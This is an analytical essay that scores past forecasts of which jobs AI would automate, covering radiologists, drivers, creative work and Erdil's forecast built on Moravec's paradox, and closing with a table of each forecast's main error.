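In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Gans, who was in the room, recalls that none of the other scientists on stage objected.

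Hinton's remark combined a forecast about AI's ability, which was partly right, with advice about jobs. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images, and by then American regulators had authorised hundreds of AI tools for radiology. According to Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz thinks that even AI that reads certain images more reliably than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes a person would not. Someone therefore has to judge each of its decisions.

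Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Inside Story reports that American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites official projections that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations. Training takes five or six years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would have had no new radiologists from about 2022, in the middle of a shortage.

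Reading scans should have been automated early, according to most of the predictors. The images are digital, archives are large, each scan is a fairly self-contained question, and later tests or surgery often reveal the right answer. Hinton's failed forecast is therefore also a warning to others who use data or verifiability to forecast jobs.

Several things kept radiologists in work. Reading scans is only part of the job, which also includes advising other doctors and, for some, carrying out procedures. The government insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Radiology caseloads also rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because of an ageing population and AI tools that made scans faster and cheaper to produce. Much of the AI in use helps radiologists do their work. One company's software drafts the conclusions of a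 radiologist's report, which the company says saves close to an hour a shift.

Demand for scans grew fast enough to absorb the time that AI tools saved radiologists. With flat demand, the same tools could have left hospitals needing fewer radiologists. Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, therefore goes too far in concluding that a job won't go away until AI can do all of its tasks.

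### Drivers

The forecast for driving was wrong in almost the opposite way. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 0.89 for taxi drivers and 0.79 for drivers of heavy trucks, and placed most transport workers in the first wave. They reasoned that a stored map of the entire road network would make navigation far simpler for a car, and that its sensors would detect more than a human driver, who can get distracted.

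Driverless vehicles now operate commercially. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, sells rides in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and by the end of 2025 it was providing several hundred thousand a week. Baidu runs similar services in China, and the American company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in Texas in 2025. But people still drive the great majority of taxis and trucks. By the end of 2025, clients had stopped buying a good deal of short writing and illustration, though Frey and Osborne had considered those jobs among the safest.

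Their 2023 explanation for the delay is persuasive. Cars encounter an enormous number of rare events, such as a snowman in the middle of a street, that may be missing from the training data. The public also tolerates far fewer mistakes from a car than from a chatbot, because a fatal crash can't be undone, while an invented reference can be deleted. Checking that the cars are safe is slow too. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a company needs a vast mileage to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

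After a 2013 forecast that was too early, Frey and Osborne were too cautious in 2023. They expected automated vehicles to stay mostly in structured places such as warehouses, harbours and mines for the time being. Within a couple of years, automated vehicles were carrying paying passengers through ordinary city traffic.

The original window of a decade or two also runs to 2033, so the forecast about drivers could still come true, but the order it predicted has already proved wrong. The number of jobs at stake was probably smaller than some estimates suggested. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, these estimates counted all three million truck and delivery drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those never drive the long motorway routes that suit the technology best.

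### Erdil's forecast from Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to give computers adult-level performance at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution, since animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been reasoning abstractly for perhaps 100,000.

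In December 2024, Erdil used this to forecast which work AI would take over next, in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would fill about 100 terabytes at one byte each, while Erdil puts the whole human genome at about 400 megabytes. Erdil argues that the genome is therefore too small to specify the connections and can specify only the brain's general design and the way it learns.

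Erdil then argues that where people still beat AI, the brain must have the better learning method, because by age 30 it has performed about 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations, no more than the training of a leading AI model uses, and has taken in much less data. Evolution would have refined that method most for skills that are very old and strongly affected survival. Communication is old too, but Erdil thinks it was under little evolutionary pressure until recently, since speaking well is of limited use when others are bad listeners.

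Evolution leaves little variation in the skills it has selected for most strongly, and people call those skills easy because nearly everyone has them. Almost all healthy adults can walk, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. So the wider the gap between typical and top performers with the same amount of training, the earlier AI should take over the task. One reader objected that people differ greatly at gymnastics and basketball, which rely on evolutionarily old physical skills. Another replied that evolution never selected for those sports in particular. Erdil treats variation in performance as one of several signals, along with the supply of data.

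The essay names four kinds of work that should go early, wholly or in part. Two years later they score as follows.

**Research reasoning.** Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research, and thought developers could buy or generate the missing data. This is the most accurate of the four forecasts. AI has moved on from school olympiads to research-level mathematics, though people still choose most of the questions.

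The forecast about software was correct but easy to make, because programmers had been using AI assistants for more than three years and freelance software posts had already fallen in 2023.

**Digital art, novels and music.** Illustration fits, though illustration orders had also begun to fall before the essay appeared. The evidence for novels is much weaker, because none of the freelance studies after 2023 looks at fiction separately.

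Erdil expected AI to automate parts of senior management, making managers much more productive while people kept the posts for social and legal reasons. The fact that companies still have human chief executives therefore doesn't count against the forecast. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI has improved large companies' decisions, so the forecast can't be scored. Schaal's index also ranks management as highly exposed, but Schaal built it from Erdil's essay.

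Erdil also expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation for longer, and so far it has. Driving is a partial exception, because it relies on sight and quick reactions, and most experienced drivers are about equally good at it.

The bigger gap is that the list omits translation and customer service, where there is at least as much evidence of early automation as in research. The variance signal would have missed much of this work. For example, trained support workers hardly differ in how well they reset passwords, yet that is an obvious task to automate early.

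### Whether the paradox was ever true

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks forecasters should stop using Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it. Testing it would mean rating a sample of all tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then checking whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI.

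Researchers have drawn their examples from the tasks that interest them. They rarely write papers about the many tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright a picture is, and few serious researchers attempt the many that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. That leaves tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other, so Moravec's paradox appears whether or not its explanation about brains is true.

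Narayanan is right about the general claim, but the objection is weaker against Erdil's version, which concerns paid work that people still do. Nobody pays staff to play noughts and crosses, and machines took over long multiplication decades ago, so a labour forecaster has good reason to make some of the selection Narayanan objects to. That doesn't justify the theory's omission of password resets, which are easy for both people and AI and still employ people.

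The MIT study of everyday text work by Mertens and colleagues comes close to a partial test of Moravec's paradox, although they did not design it as one. If tasks that are hard for people were easy for AI, raters should have accepted more of its answers on tasks that take people longer, but they accepted slightly fewer. Time is only a rough measure of difficulty, and the study left out physical work, where the paradox looks strongest. Still, the study shows no sign of the paradox among desk tasks. The remaining evidence for it is that AI has learned office work before manual work, which is useful to know but is only one broad contrast.

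Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired in the 1980s worked only in small, closed worlds with fixed rules. Open-ended reasoning turned out to need common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox. Narayanan doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, and suggests that AI's limits come from a lack of verifiers and real-world knowledge. This explanation is close to Karpathy's account of verifiability, and it fits the uneven results in research better than the evolutionary one does.

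Some of his scepticism has aged less well. He writes that AI reasoning that could replace human expertise in scientific research is still very much unsolved, and that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. AI has since made a lot of progress in mathematics, which counts against his forecast. But mathematics is the science with the most reliable verifiers, so his explanation holds up better. He also warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when performance jumped. The main ideas behind that jump dated from the 1980s.

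Narayanan suggests that people stop predicting breakthroughs and instead react during the long period when businesses are still adopting them. Factories took 40 years to switch from steam to electric power, and Waymo had been testing on public roads for more than 15 years before most people paid attention. His advice suits driving and radiology but fits coding rather poorly, because businesses adopted AI coding tools soon after the tools became capable.

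### Explaining the order after the fact

The three predictors have a similar selection problem. Data availability looks convincing partly because readers already know that AI is good at writing and code. Karpathy proposed verifiability after training on checkable problems had produced large gains in mathematics and programming. The economists who built the chaining model tested it on records of how people were already using Claude.

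Data availability is the oldest of the three predictors. Frey and Osborne stated it in 2013, more strongly than most people do now, but still wrongly put writers near the bottom of their list of occupations at risk of automation. Although they had the right predictor, they had to decide for each occupation where data would help, and they judged writing by its originality instead of by the amount of existing text.

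Having several predictors also makes it easy to explain any outcome. Translation was automated early because of its data, even though results are hard to check. Radiologists kept their jobs because of liability, even though the data and the checks were good. Niche stock pictures switched to AI because of cost, even though examples were scarce. Each explanation may be correct, but someone with the same predictors in 2016 could have used them to defend Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

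In a fair test, forecasters would fix the scores and their weights before the results come in, and state whether they are forecasting ability, use, pay or employment. The test would include tasks for which the predictors give different forecasts. The forecasts should also do better than a crude rule such as "desk work before manual work", which gets much of the order right.

The ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in March 2023 are the nearest thing to a completed test. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares them with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure across 756 occupations and finds a correlation of 0.64. Part of that correlation is built in, because Anthropic's measure leaves out tasks that the same raters thought infeasible. The ratings' match with Microsoft's Copilot records from 2024 is better evidence, since Microsoft did not use the ratings as a filter. The ratings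 were therefore a decent forecast of adoption, but the raters did not use any of the three predictors, so their success doesn't show that any of the three works.

Some forecasts that do rest on a predictor have now been published. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores 894 occupations by how feasible it would be to train AI on their tasks through reinforcement learning, which makes it an index of verifiability. The occupations to watch are those where its scores differ from the 2023 ratings. Schaal published scores in October 2025 and says it is too early to know whether they will last. Beckett makes a narrower, more easily checked prediction that AI will tune databases well before it handles a whole outage alone.

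The table leaves out these forecasts because their outcomes are not yet known. It gives the main error in each older forecast and includes the 2023 ratings for comparison.

| Forecast | Date | What it expected | By late 2026 | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, creative work | 2013 | Writing, art and software among the last to go | AI does much short writing, illustration and coding | Capability: they thought someone had to spell out what makes work good |
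| Frey and Osborne, driving | 2013 | Taxi and truck drivers in the first wave | Driverless services in some cities; most drivers still work | Timing: rare events and low tolerance of accidents |
| Hinton, radiologists | 2016 | AI better than radiologists in five to ten years, so no need to train more | AI helps with scans and reports; about 10% more radiologists | Jobs: he treated one task as the whole occupation |
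| McKinsey | 2017 | Creative and language skills decades away | McKinsey itself moved the date forward 20 to 25 years in 2023 | Timing |
| Frey and Osborne, language models | 2023 | Models near their limit; call-centre operators will vanish | Models far stronger; world call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak | Capability: they expected the supply of text to set the limit |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 2023 | Language models speed up writing, programming and other desk work most | Copilot use in 2024 followed the ratings fairly closely | Little error on adoption; the ratings did not forecast jobs |
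| Erdil | 2024 | Research reasoning, software, digital art and parts of management early | Good on mathematics, software and illustration; unproven on novels and management | Coverage: the list omits translation and routine customer service |
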